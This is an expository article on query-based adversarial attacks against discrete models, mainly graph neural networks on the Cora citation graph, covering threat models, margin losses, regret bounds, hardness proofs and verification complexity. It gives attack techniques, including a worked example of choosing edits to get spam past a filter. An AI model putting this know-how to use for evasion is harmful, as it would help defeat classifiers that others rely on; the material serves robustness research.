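# Bandit methods for query-based attacks on discrete models: regret bounds and the difficulty of binary choices

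## Background: discrete inputs, query answers and regret

In a query-based attack on a machine-learning model, the attacker searches for an input that makes the model fail. The attacker can send inputs and read the answers but cannot see inside the model. Each input sent, together with its answer, is a query. Robustness testers run these attacks to learn how small a change to an input can make a prediction wrong. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, but many other inputs change only in whole steps. For example, a link in a network is present or absent, a word is in a text or not, and a box on a form is ticked or empty. A model that takes such inputs is called a discrete model.

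Bandit methods are learning procedures for choosing repeatedly among options when each try reveals only the chosen option's result. An attacker can use one to pick the next change to an input based on the answers so far. Part of their appeal is that many come with a regret bound, a theorem that limits how much worse the method's choices are, added up over all tries, than the best single choice would have been. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2022) gives such a bound for attacks on the links of a graph. How useful a regret bound is to a tester depends on exactly what it compares and on assumptions that discrete inputs can break.

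### A network that labels papers by their links

Researchers often test these attacks on Cora, a small citation graph. According to NetSet, an online collection of graph datasets, its nodes are 2,708 machine-learning papers and its links are 5,429 citations among them. Each paper also has a vector of 1,433 zeros and ones that records which words from a dictionary appear in it. The papers fall into seven classes, which *Graph Signal Processing* (2020) lists as case-based, genetic algorithms, neural networks, probabilistic methods, reinforcement learning, rule learning and theory. The classifier trains on a few papers with known classes, then predicts a paper's class from its words and links.

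*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the classifier that many of these attacks target. Each layer replaces a paper's vector with a weighted sum of that vector and the vectors of the papers it links to, then multiplies the sum by learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function. With two layers, the prediction for a paper depends on everything up to two links away. A final step turns the second layer's output into seven probabilities that add up to one.

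Trained on 20 labelled papers per class, the network classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly, while a comparable network that ignored the links got 55.1%. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from the links, so an attacker who can change them can reduce it.

Suppose an attacker targets one paper v in Cora, so that N = 2,708, with a budget of B = 5 link changes. This budget is large for Cora because the graph is sparse. If one ignores the direction of citations, as Kipf and Welling do, the average paper has about four links, so the attacker could delete all of them and still have one change left. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) allowed only one deletion on Cora because they thought that, in such a sparse graph, two or more might change the correct answer.

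### What the attacker knows and may do

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, can do and wants. In the threat model used by Wang and colleagues, the attacker controls node v. She knows which nodes v links to, as the holder of a social-network account knows her own contacts, and she can add or remove links between v and any other node. She can query the model about v but has no access to its learned weights. She succeeds if the model assigns v to any wrong class.

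This threat model describes an evasion attack, which begins after the network has finished training. In a poisoning attack, the network trains on the altered graph. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of attacks on graphs whose nodes have features. It describes poisoning as the more realistic case, because graph classifiers often train on the same graph they later label. A fixed model is still the natural assumption for a query-based attack, because if the model retrained between two queries, the answers would describe different functions.

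With score feedback, which Wang and colleagues assume, the attacker receives the probability of every class, while with label feedback she receives only the predicted class. Dai and colleagues treated these as separate settings. *Sign-OPT* (2019), a method for label feedback, presents that setting as the most challenging and the most practical.

The literature uses "black-box" for both, and also for attacks with even less information. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, gave the attacker no access to the model's parameters or predictions, and *Blackknife* (2026) describes an attack on a single target node that never uses the victim model's output. Comparing two "black-box" success rates therefore requires knowing how many answers each attacker saw, and of which kind.

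Testers have several reasons to care about this case. Some real adversaries resemble the one in the threat model. Zügner and colleagues point to spammers who plant false information in social networks, and Dai and colleagues to a borrower who improves a credit score by befriending people with good credit. Attacks can also reveal a model's weaknesses. Dai and colleagues attacked a network that passed information along four steps, and found that connecting two nodes four steps apart could fool it, which suggests that it made poor use of information from that distance. An attack that needs only the model's answers can also test defences that merely hide its gradients (the slopes of its loss, which most attacks follow). Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) warn in *EvA* that such defences can give a false sense of security.

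Attacks that change existing parts of a graph may be unrealistic. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) points out that such changes take permission the attacker may lack, and that large changes can set off alarms. This hardly matters to a tester who owns the model, but it matters a good deal to anyone estimating risk from a measured success rate.

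For a sense of scale, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, re-ran six published attacks under one protocol. On Cora, with a graph convolutional network as the victim, one link change at test time was enough to flip between 26% and 32% of the targets; a naive baseline that chose links by node degree and features managed 13%. (These attackers had the training data and built a stand-in model from it, so the figures are not for query attacks.)

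Such numbers depend heavily on the choice of targets. In the poisoning tests on three citation graphs, attacks on nodes with many links succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time, with no defence in place. This may be because an added neighbour has less weight when the target has many links. In the network's weighted sum, a neighbour u of v has weight 1/√(d_v d_u), where d is a node's number of links plus one. Suppose the attacker adds a neighbour that then has four links. Its weight is 1/5 if v also ends up with four links, and about 0.04 if v ends up with a hundred.

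### The attack as a minimisation problem

Write a for the vector of v's present links: a_u is 1 if v and u have a link, and 0 if not. The attacker chooses a perturbation vector s of N zeros and ones, where a one means that the link changes state. The altered input is a ⊕ s, where ⊕ (exclusive or) flips every entry of a at which s has a one. With only four possible neighbours, a = (1, 0, 0, 1) and s = (1, 1, 0, 0) give a ⊕ s = (0, 1, 0, 1): the first link disappears and the second appears. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, slightly simplified, the problem is to

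minimise L(a ⊕ s) over all s in {0,1}^N,

subject to s_1 + … + s_N ≤ B and, optionally, c_1 s_1 + … + c_N s_N ≤ C.

Here L is a loss that is low when the attack goes well, c_u is the cost of changing the link to u, and C is a limit on the total cost. The variable a could also record which boxes are ticked on a loan application, since nothing in this formulation is specific to graphs.

A cost limit may not restrict an attack at all. In their Cora experiments, Wang and colleagues drew each link's cost from between 1 and 5, and by default allowed B = 5 links and a total cost of C = 25. Five links cost at most 25, so at those settings the cost limit excludes no set of links that B allows.

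For L they use the margin loss, the true class's probability minus the highest other probability. If y is the true class and p_k(x) is the probability that the network gives to class k on input x, then

L(x) = p_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x).

When the margin loss is below zero, a wrong class has overtaken the true one and the attack has succeeded. Suppose v is a paper on neural networks, and the classifier gives that class a probability of 0.62, probabilistic methods 0.21, and the other five classes 0.17 in total. The margin loss is 0.62 − 0.21 = 0.41. After two link changes, the probabilities of the first two classes are 0.45 and 0.38, and the loss is 0.07. After five, they are 0.36 and 0.47, the loss is −0.11, and the classifier labels the paper as probabilistic methods. An attacker with only label feedback would receive "neural networks" for both of the first two inputs and could not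 tell that the second was much closer to success.

The attacker needs the true class y to compute the margin and the loss. Wang and colleagues attack only papers that the network classifies correctly, so the attacker can learn y from one query on the unchanged input. They also cut the loss off at −κ, where κ is a confidence level the attacker chooses, so that a search gains nothing by pushing a successful attack past that point. Setting κ = 1 removes the cutoff, because the margin always lies between −1 and 1.

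Other losses track success less closely. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends only on the true class's probability. If the network gives a paper's true class a probability of 0.36, the cross-entropy is the same whether the most likely other class has 0.47 or 0.20, but the network misclassifies the paper only in the first case. Ma and colleagues found a similar gap across whole sets of nodes, where their first attacks greatly increased the classification loss but did not significantly increase the error rate.

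### Counting the candidates

The number of ways to choose five links out of 2,708 is

2,708 × 2,707 × 2,706 × 2,705 × 2,704 / 120 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵.

One of the 2,708 entries represents a link from v to itself, which is useless to the attacker, but excluding it does not change the rounded figure. Including sets of four or fewer links does not change it either, because nearly all sets of at most five links contain exactly five.

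| Links changed | Possible sets | Time to try all at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,708 | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 3.7 million | 1 hour |
| 3 | 3.3 billion | 38 days |
| 4 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 71 years |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 38,000 years |

Exhaustive search is practical at the top of the table. Dai and colleagues tried every deletion of one link within two steps of the target, and the network's accuracy on Cora fell from 81.0% to 70.7%. No attack under the same restriction can do better, so this figure is a useful benchmark for other methods. A genetic search with score feedback reduced accuracy to 71.2%. There is no such benchmark for five links. The attacker in this example may change only v's own links. If she could change any five of the 3.7 million possible links in Cora, as the more general formulation of Akhondzadeh and colleagues permits, there would be about 5.5 × 10³⁰ possible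 sets.

A problem with many possible solutions can still be easy. If each link change moved the loss by a fixed amount, regardless of the other changes, the attacker could find the optimum by testing each of the 2,708 changes once and keeping the five best. In real networks, however, Akhondzadeh and colleagues found many pairs of links whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, flipping either link alone lowers the loss, but flipping both raises it. The general problem is NP-hard, so no method solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP.

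### Bandits and regret

The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe a gambler who faces a row of machines, called arms, and must choose one to play each round. Playing the machine that has paid best so far is exploitation, and trying others that might pay better is exploration. The gambler must divide her coins between the two. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that a purely greedy gambler can do badly, because one unlucky first coin may stop her from ever playing the best machine again. In each round she sees only the payout of the machine she played, a restriction called bandit feedback.

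In the attack, each permitted perturbation vector s is an arm, and playing it means sending the input a ⊕ s and computing the loss from the answer. Unlike a slot machine, whose payout is random, a trained network normally gives the same answer to the same input, so the attacker gains nothing by trying a vector twice. The only uncertainty is about the vectors the attacker has not tried, which are practically all of them with the 50 queries that Wang and colleagues allow by default.

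Regret measures how well the choices went. Shorten L(a ⊕ s) to L(s), let s(1), …, s(T) be the vectors tried in T queries, and let s* be the best fixed one. Then

Reg(T) = L(s(1)) + … + L(s(T)) − T × L(s*).

Bandit methods usually choose partly at random, so theorems tend to bound the expected regret. Suppose the best vector has a loss of −0.11 and four queries return losses of 0.41, 0.30, 0.07 and −0.11. These add up to 0.67, whereas querying the best vector four times would have given −0.44, so the regret is 1.11. The average regret, Reg(T)/T, is about 0.28. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) defines regret more generally, for losses that an opponent may change from round to round. An attack on a fixed model is an easier case in which the loss function does not change.

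Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T. The average regret per query then tends to zero. As Hazan puts it, the method does as well on average, in the long run, as the best fixed choice in hindsight. The table compares three rates of growth, with the average regret per query in brackets.

| Queries T | Regret 0.3 × T | Regret T^(3/4) | Regret √T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 (0.30) | 32 (0.32) | 10 (0.10) |
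| 10,000 | 3,000 (0.30) | 1,000 (0.10) | 100 (0.01) |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 (0.30) | 31,623 (0.03) | 1,000 (0.001) |

Regret in the first column grows linearly, so the average regret per query is the same after a million queries as after a hundred. Regret in the other two columns grows sublinearly. At 100 queries, though, the linear regret is slightly lower than T^(3/4), so sublinear growth alone doesn't guarantee lower regret in a short attack.

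A tester wants one damaging input and may not care about the total over all queries. The two are linked because the smallest of T losses is never larger than their average. If the average regret is 0.03 and the best vector has a loss of −0.11, at least one query had a loss of −0.08 or lower, and the attack succeeded.

### Lipschitz and convex losses

When there are far more arms than queries, the attacker must use the answer about one vector to infer the losses of others. Proofs of regret bounds justify this inference with assumptions about the loss, two of which are very common.

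A loss is Lipschitz if the rate at which it changes is bounded. This means there is a constant C_L such that |L(u) − L(w)| ≤ C_L ‖u − w‖ for all u and w, where ‖u − w‖ is straight-line distance. Two perturbation vectors that differ in m places are √m apart. In the example above, two link changes moved the loss from 0.41 to 0.07, so C_L must be at least 0.34/√2 ≈ 0.24. The five changes moved it by 0.52 over a distance of √5, which requires only 0.23. Observations like these give lower bounds on C_L but no upper bound, because some untried vector may change the loss more steeply.

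A function L is convex if, on the straight line between any two points u and w, it never rises above the chord that joins its values at those points: L((1 − α)u + αw) ≤ (1 − α)L(u) + αL(w) for every α between 0 and 1. For example, x² is convex; halfway between 0 and 1 it equals 0.25, and the chord is at 0.5. Convexity helps a search because any point that is lowest in its neighbourhood is lowest everywhere, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally lowest.

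Wang and colleagues assume a convex loss in their regret analysis, though they acknowledge that the loss of a real network is often not convex. Discrete inputs pose a more basic problem, because convexity is defined using the points between any two inputs. The point halfway between a link and no link would be half a link, which no citation graph contains.

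## Showing that the binary problem is hard

An attacker on a discrete model can face two separate difficulties. If she has a full copy of the network, she can compute the loss of any set of link changes herself, but there are 1.2 × 10¹⁵ sets to choose from, and finding the best one may take more computing than she has. If she has unlimited computing but no copy of the network, she has to learn about the loss from the model's answers, and she may run out of queries before she has learned enough. NP-hardness concerns only the first difficulty. Query complexity measures the second, as the number of answers that any method needs, however much computing it has.

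### The knapsack argument

In the 0-1 knapsack problem, a hiker has N items, each with a value and a weight. She takes each item whole or leaves it behind, and wants the most valuable selection her bag can carry. The problem is NP-hard. Wang and colleagues prove in one sentence that their attack problem is NP-hard, on the grounds that it is "a type of knapsack problem". *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses the same argument for categorical inputs, such as entries in a system log, and cites an earlier paper for it.

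Resembling the knapsack problem does not prove that a problem is hard, because some special cases of knapsack are easy. For example, finding the largest of N positive numbers is a knapsack problem in which the numbers are the values, every item weighs 1, and the bag can carry a total weight of 1. The best selection is the largest number, which can be found with N − 1 comparisons.

A valid proof reduces a problem already known to be hard to the binary problem, not the other way around. Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, such as "is there a selection worth at least V?". The class P contains the questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.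 A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If A is NP-hard, then so is B, because combining the reduction with a fast algorithm for B would give a fast algorithm for A.

To show that the attack problem is hard, one must start from an arbitrary knapsack problem and build an attack problem from it. Rewriting the attack problem as a knapsack problem would show only that it is no harder than knapsack.

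The repair is short. Take any N items with values g_u, weights c_u and a bag of capacity C. Build an attack in which the target v has no links at first, a link to u costs c_u, and the total cost may not exceed C. Set B = N, so that the limit on the number of links excludes nothing, and let the loss be linear:

L(s) = L₀ − (g_1 s_1 + … + g_N s_N).

The set with the lowest loss is now the most valuable selection that fits in the bag, so an algorithm that solves every attack problem quickly would also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

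A simple graph network produces essentially this loss. Each node u has a single feature, g_u, and v subtracts the sum of its neighbours' features from the true class's score. With two classes, the margin loss is tanh(d/2), where d is the true class's score minus the other class's score. This loss strictly increases with d, so the same sets are best even though it is not linear in s.

Unequal costs make the choice difficult. Suppose C = 6, one link lowers the loss by 0.24 at a cost of 4, and two others each lower it by 0.17 at a cost of 3. The first link lowers the loss the most, both in total and per unit of cost (0.060 against 0.057). But an attacker who takes it has only 2 left, which is too little for either of the others. The other two links together cost 6 and lower the loss by 0.34.

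### Why the repaired argument is still weak

Knapsack is one of the easier NP-hard problems. If the costs are whole numbers, an attacker with a linear loss can go through the links one at a time and record the largest drop in the loss so far for each number of links and each total cost. With B = 5, C = 25 and N = 2,708, the table has about 340,000 entries, which a laptop can fill in a moment. The method becomes slow only when the costs have so many digits that C grows exponentially with N. Link costs between 1 and 5, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, are far too small to cause this.

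Even with very long numbers, an attacker can get close to the optimum. If she first rounds the values g_u to multiples of a suitable small unit, she can use a similar table to find a selection worth at least 1 − ε times the best one, in time polynomial in N and 1/ε. For example, if the best set lowers the loss from 0.41 to −0.11, a drop of 0.52, then a selection that achieves 99% of this drop lowers the loss to about −0.105, and the attack still succeeds.

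When all changes cost the same, the attacker doesn't need the table and can just sort the links by g_u and keep the best. Sorting is also enough under the default settings of Wang and colleagues, where the cost limit excludes no set of five links. The same is true of the problem of Bao and colleagues, whose budget counts the modified features. For a linear loss, their attacker would find the most damaging replacement for each feature and then sort.

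Wang and colleagues attribute the hardness of their problem to its binary variables, but the problem that sorting solves also has binary variables. If an attack with equal costs is hard, the loss must make it hard, and a proof must use what a network can compute.

### A graph network that checks a formula

A stronger reduction starts from 3-SAT. An instance is a formula such as "(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₄)". Each bracket is a clause containing at most three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means it is both NP-hard and in NP.

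Any formula with n variables and m clauses can be turned into a graph with a target node v and one node u_i for each variable x_i. The node v starts without links, and a link between v and u_i means that x_i is true. The network then works in three steps.

1. Node u_i has a one-hot feature vector, with a one in place i and zeros elsewhere. When v sums its neighbours' features, the result is its own adjacency vector. With three variables and links to u_1 and u_3, for example, the sum is (1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 1).
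2. The update layer contains one unit per clause, which computes ReLU(1 − t). Here t is the number of true literals in the clause, and ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A literal has the value x_i or 1 − x_i, so t is a linear function of the adjacency vector, as a network unit requires.
3. The last layer adds up the outputs to get F, the number of false clauses. The true class gets the score F and the other class gets ½.

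The network predicts the true class as long as at least one clause is false, and switches to the other class when all clauses are true. The attacker has a budget of B = n changes, each counting equally, so some set of changes alters the prediction exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If setting all variables to false satisfies the formula, the prediction is wrong before any change. The reduction checks for this case first and, if it holds, outputs a small network known to be vulnerable. The network has only m hidden units, so it is quick to build.

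The problem is also in NP, because one run of the network is enough to check a proposed set of flips. Deciding whether any permitted set of flips changes the label is therefore NP-complete, even when all flips have the same cost and no number in the problem has many digits.

Here is a formula with three variables, where ∨ stands for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃).

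In the second clause, t = (1 − x₁) + x₂ + x₃, so its unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃). The units for the other four clauses compute ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). The margin loss is tanh((F − ½)/2).

| New links from v | Outputs, in the order of the clauses | F | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| u₁ | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
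| u₂ | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| u₃ | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| u₁, u₂ | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.24 |
| u₁, u₃ | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.24 |
| u₂, u₃ | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.24 |
| u₁, u₂, u₃ | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.24 |

Any two links together change the label, but one link alone or all three do not. No single link changes the loss, so an attacker who tests the links one by one learns nothing about which ones to combine. With three variables she can try all eight sets, but with 300 there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets to try.

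Unlike with knapsack, settling for an approximate answer doesn't help here. Multiplying both scores by 20 makes the margin loss about −1 if every clause is true and about +1 otherwise. A fast method that always came within 1.9 of the lowest possible loss would then decide 3-SAT, even though the loss never varies by more than 2.

The hardness result has two limits in the running example. First, it needs a budget that grows with the graph. If B stays at five, any sizeable graph has fewer than N⁵ sets, so trying them all takes polynomial time and the NP-hardness result does not apply. That search could still take far too long, 38,000 years on Cora at 1,000 sets a second. The budget can grow slowly, however, since adding nodes that the network ignores makes the same proof work for a budget of √N. Second, the reduction builds its network by hand. It shows that some graph networks are hard to attack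 optimally, but a network trained on Cora may not be one of them.

All of this also assumes that P ≠ NP, which was still unproved in late November 2026. On 25 November, Maier (2026) wrote in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that most researchers believe the two classes differ, and that a public project with 117 AI agents had come no closer to an answer. Three days later, Basu and Sabin (2026) still treated a solution as hypothetical in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

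Related questions are being settled quickly. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In October, as *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reported, OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The reduction above does not rely on this hypothesis, but any paper that used it to argue that optimal attacks take exponential time now rests on a false premise.

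### Complexity results for verification

A defender faces the same question when verifying a model, which means using its weights to prove that no permitted change alters the label. If deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete, then deciding whether the model is robust is coNP-complete. A successful attack is a short certificate that a model is not robust, but a robust model may have no short certificate of its robustness.

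Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. For the easier half of the proof, that the problem belongs to NP, they guess an input and check it. This leaves a gap, because a certificate must be short and the inputs are real numbers, which can have any number of digits. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, closed the gap by instead guessing which ReLU units are active, which reduces the problem to a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. Link changes avoid this difficulty because a perturbation vector is only N bits long.

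Tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, are a common choice for data such as loan applications. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) reduce 3-SAT to the problem of finding an input that an ensemble scores as positive. The ensemble has one tree per clause, and each tree tests the variables of its clause. The single path on which the clause is false outputs minus the number of clauses, and every other path outputs 1. With 13 clauses, a satisfying assignment scores 13, and an assignment with one false clause scores 12 − 13 = −1. The total is therefore positive only if the assignment satisfies the formula. This makes finding a positive input NP-complete even with no limit on the number of changes. Kantchelian and colleagues nevertheless computed optimal attacks with an integer-programming solver, and report acceptable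 running times for all common models. They had suspected this would be possible, since ensembles produced by ordinary training may be easier to attack than ones built from formulas.

*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) proves that verifying robustness to link changes in graph networks is coNP-complete. The proof starts from subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a list of positive whole numbers add up to a given total. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 6 and the total is 8. The target has four neighbours, whose features are 3, 5, 6 and −8. The network sums the features of the remaining neighbours and changes its label if the result is zero. Deleting the link to the 6 leaves 3 + 5 − 8 = 0, so the attack succeeds. The attacker may delete at most three of the four links, which stops her from reaching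 zero by deleting them all.

For networks that sum or average over neighbours, this reduction from subset-sum uses one fixed network for all instances, while the 3-SAT reduction needs a new network for each formula. But subset-sum, like knapsack, is hard only when its numbers have many digits, whereas the 3-SAT reduction works with zeros and ones. Verification can therefore be hard for a fixed network if the features are long numbers, and even with one-hot features if the network varies from instance to instance.

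Lu and colleagues also found that typical cases can be easy. Their program computes upper and lower bounds on the class scores while some links are still undecided. If the bounds settle the question, it stops. Otherwise, it picks another undecided link and tries both possibilities. They ran it on all 2,708 papers in Cora with four-layer networks and budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions, for a total of 10,832 cases. For networks that sum over neighbours, it gave exact answers within the 300-second limit in all but six cases, and took 0.22 seconds on average.

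The restriction to deletions probably explains much of this. They treated citations as directed, so a paper in Cora has only two incoming links on average, which leaves few sets of links to delete. An attacker who can also add links has thousands of candidates. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) also allows additions, but only when the set of changeable links is moderate in size. Lu and colleagues knew of no tool with reported exact results for networks beyond four layers and 32 hidden values per node in each layer, though they say their own program can handle more layers.

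Much stronger hardness results also exist for the broader question of whether a network accepts any graph at all, rather than a changed version of a given graph. For networks that compute with finite precision, *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) shows that this problem is NP-complete when the number of nodes is limited. Without that limit, *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) shows that it is among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

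*Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026) considers graphs of any size whose nodes have at most three links and whose features can be any fractions. The proof, whose idea came from the AI model GPT-6 Astra, stores the states of an exponentially long computation in the features of a tree-shaped graph, and the network checks that each step follows from the one before. The problem is therefore at least as hard as any problem whose certificates may be exponentially long. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that, for networks that classify whole graphs of unlimited size, no algorithm can answer every instance correctly.

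None of these stronger results applies to an attack with a link budget. Sälzer and Lange note in that paper that a bounded number of changes to a given graph leaves only finitely many inputs, which an algorithm can in principle check one by one. A paper is therefore wrong to cite undecidability as the reason its budgeted attack needs a heuristic.

### Finding one set among K

An attacker without the model's weights faces a limit that no amount of computation can remove. Suppose there are K permitted sets of link changes. One hidden set, chosen uniformly at random, has a loss of −0.11, and all the others have a loss of 0.41.

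A query that misses returns 0.41 wherever the hidden set is, so the attacker learns only that she can cross one candidate off. Until she hits the hidden set, all her answers are the same and cannot guide her next choice. She might as well write down the order of her queries in advance, and since repeats are useless, each set should appear in it once. The hidden set is equally likely to be in any of the K positions. The average number of queries, including the one that hits, is therefore

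(1 + 2 + … + K)/K = (K + 1)/2.

Choosing the order at random does not help, because the average is the same for every order. Every method therefore has at least one hidden set on which it needs at least (K + 1)/2 queries on average. The bound applies even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, so it would hold even if P = NP.

On Cora with five link changes, the search would take an average of 6 × 10¹⁴ queries, or about 19,000 years at 1,000 queries a second. With 50 queries, the chance of success is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Each miss adds 0.41 − (−0.11) = 0.52 to the regret, so the regret grows linearly throughout the search.

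Assuming that the loss is Lipschitz does not rule this case out. Two different perturbation vectors are at least a distance of 1 apart, so the loss in this case satisfies the condition with C_L = 0.52. Every margin loss on binary vectors satisfies it with C_L = 2, because the margin always lies between −1 and 1. Assuming a Lipschitz constant of 2 therefore gives the attacker no new information when the inputs are binary.

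A graph network can easily have such a loss. With one-hot features, a single unit can compute ReLU(1 − m), where m is the number of places in which s differs from the hidden set. The unit outputs 1 for the hidden set and 0 for every other set. If the other class gets this output as its score and the true class gets ½, only the hidden set changes the label. An attacker who had the weights could identify the hidden set without searching, because the unit's weights are positive for links in the hidden set and negative for all other links.

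If the loss is linear, by contrast, the attacker can compute the loss of every set of links from N + 1 queries, one on the unchanged input and one for each single link.

An attacker who knows the general design of the formula-checking network can also work out what it computes in a polynomial number of queries. A clause is false exactly when all its literals are false, so the indicator that it is false (1 if false, 0 if true) is a product of at most three factors, each x_i or 1 − x_i. The number of false clauses, F, is therefore a polynomial of degree at most three, and its values on all sets of up to three links determine it everywhere. Finding those values takes about N³/6 queries, or 3.3 billion for a graph with as many nodes as Cora. The attacker must then find a set of links that makes F zero, which is NP-hard even when F is fully known.

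| Loss | Computing the best set when the loss is known | Queries needed if computing is free |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal costs | sorting | N + 1 |
| Linear, unequal costs | NP-hard, but easy to approximate | N + 1 |
| Number of false clauses | NP-hard, even to approximate | about N³/6 |
| One hidden set | immediate | (K + 1)/2 on average |

A proof that an attack problem is NP-hard does not show how many queries the attack needs. Guaranteeing that a bandit method will find a good set within a realistic number of queries requires a property of the loss, such as convexity or submodularity, that rules out hidden sets.

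## Choosing the arms when the options are finite

Standard bandit methods choose from a fixed list of arms, so an attacker must first decide what to list. A list of every permitted set of changes contains the best attack but is far too long to try out, with 1.2 × 10¹⁵ arms for five links in Cora. Listing only single changes reduces this to a manageable 2,708 arms, but the best attack is usually a combination of several of them.

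Most papers on these methods use rewards, which the learner tries to maximize, instead of losses. Regret is then T times the best arm's average reward, minus the learner's expected total reward from the arms it chose.

The methods also assume that an arm's reward varies randomly around a fixed average. A trained network always gives the same answer to the same input, so the randomness has to come from elsewhere, such as a fresh batch of inputs. Suppose a tester compares three edits that might get spam past a filter. In each round she applies one edit to ten new spam messages, and the reward is the fraction that gets through.

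### Upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound is an optimistic estimate of an arm's average reward. It consists of the average so far plus a bonus, which is larger for arms with fewer tries. In every round the learner picks the arm with the highest bound, a principle that *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) calls "optimism in the face of uncertainty". In UCB1, a common version, an arm with average reward m after n tries has the score

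m + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of tries so far on all arms together. The tester starts by trying each edit once, and gets rewards of 0.60 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.20 for C.

| Tries so far | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Next try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 + 1.48 = 2.08 | 0.50 + 1.48 = 1.98 | 0.20 + 1.48 = 1.68 | A, reward 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 + 1.18 = 1.68 | 0.50 + 1.67 = 2.17 | 0.20 + 1.67 = 1.87 | B, reward 0.70 |
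| 5 | 0.50 + 1.27 = 1.77 | 0.60 + 1.27 = 1.87 | 0.20 + 1.79 = 1.99 | C, reward 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.50 + 1.34 = 1.84 | 0.60 + 1.34 = 1.94 | 0.15 + 1.34 = 1.49 | B |

Edit C gets a second try despite its poor start because a single batch of ten messages is weak evidence. After another bad result, its score falls well below the others'.

The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For independent rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that an arm's true average exceeds its observed average by x or more is at most e^(−2nx²). Setting x equal to the bonus makes this bound t⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 after ten tries.

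This is also why the regret grows only logarithmically. Let Δ be the gap between the true averages of the best arm and a worse arm, and suppose that every observed average is within its bonus of the truth. The best arm's score is then at least its true average, while the worse arm's score is at most its true average plus twice its bonus. The worse arm can be chosen only while twice its bonus is at least Δ, which means n ≤ 8 ln t / Δ². Each of these tries adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds at most about 8 ln T / Δ in total.

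If the two worse edits have gaps of 0.1 and 0.4, the regret bound after a million rounds is about 1,380, or 0.0014 per round. After 1,000 rounds it is about 690, which is too high to be useful, because choosing the worst edit every time would give a regret of only 400.

### Thompson sampling

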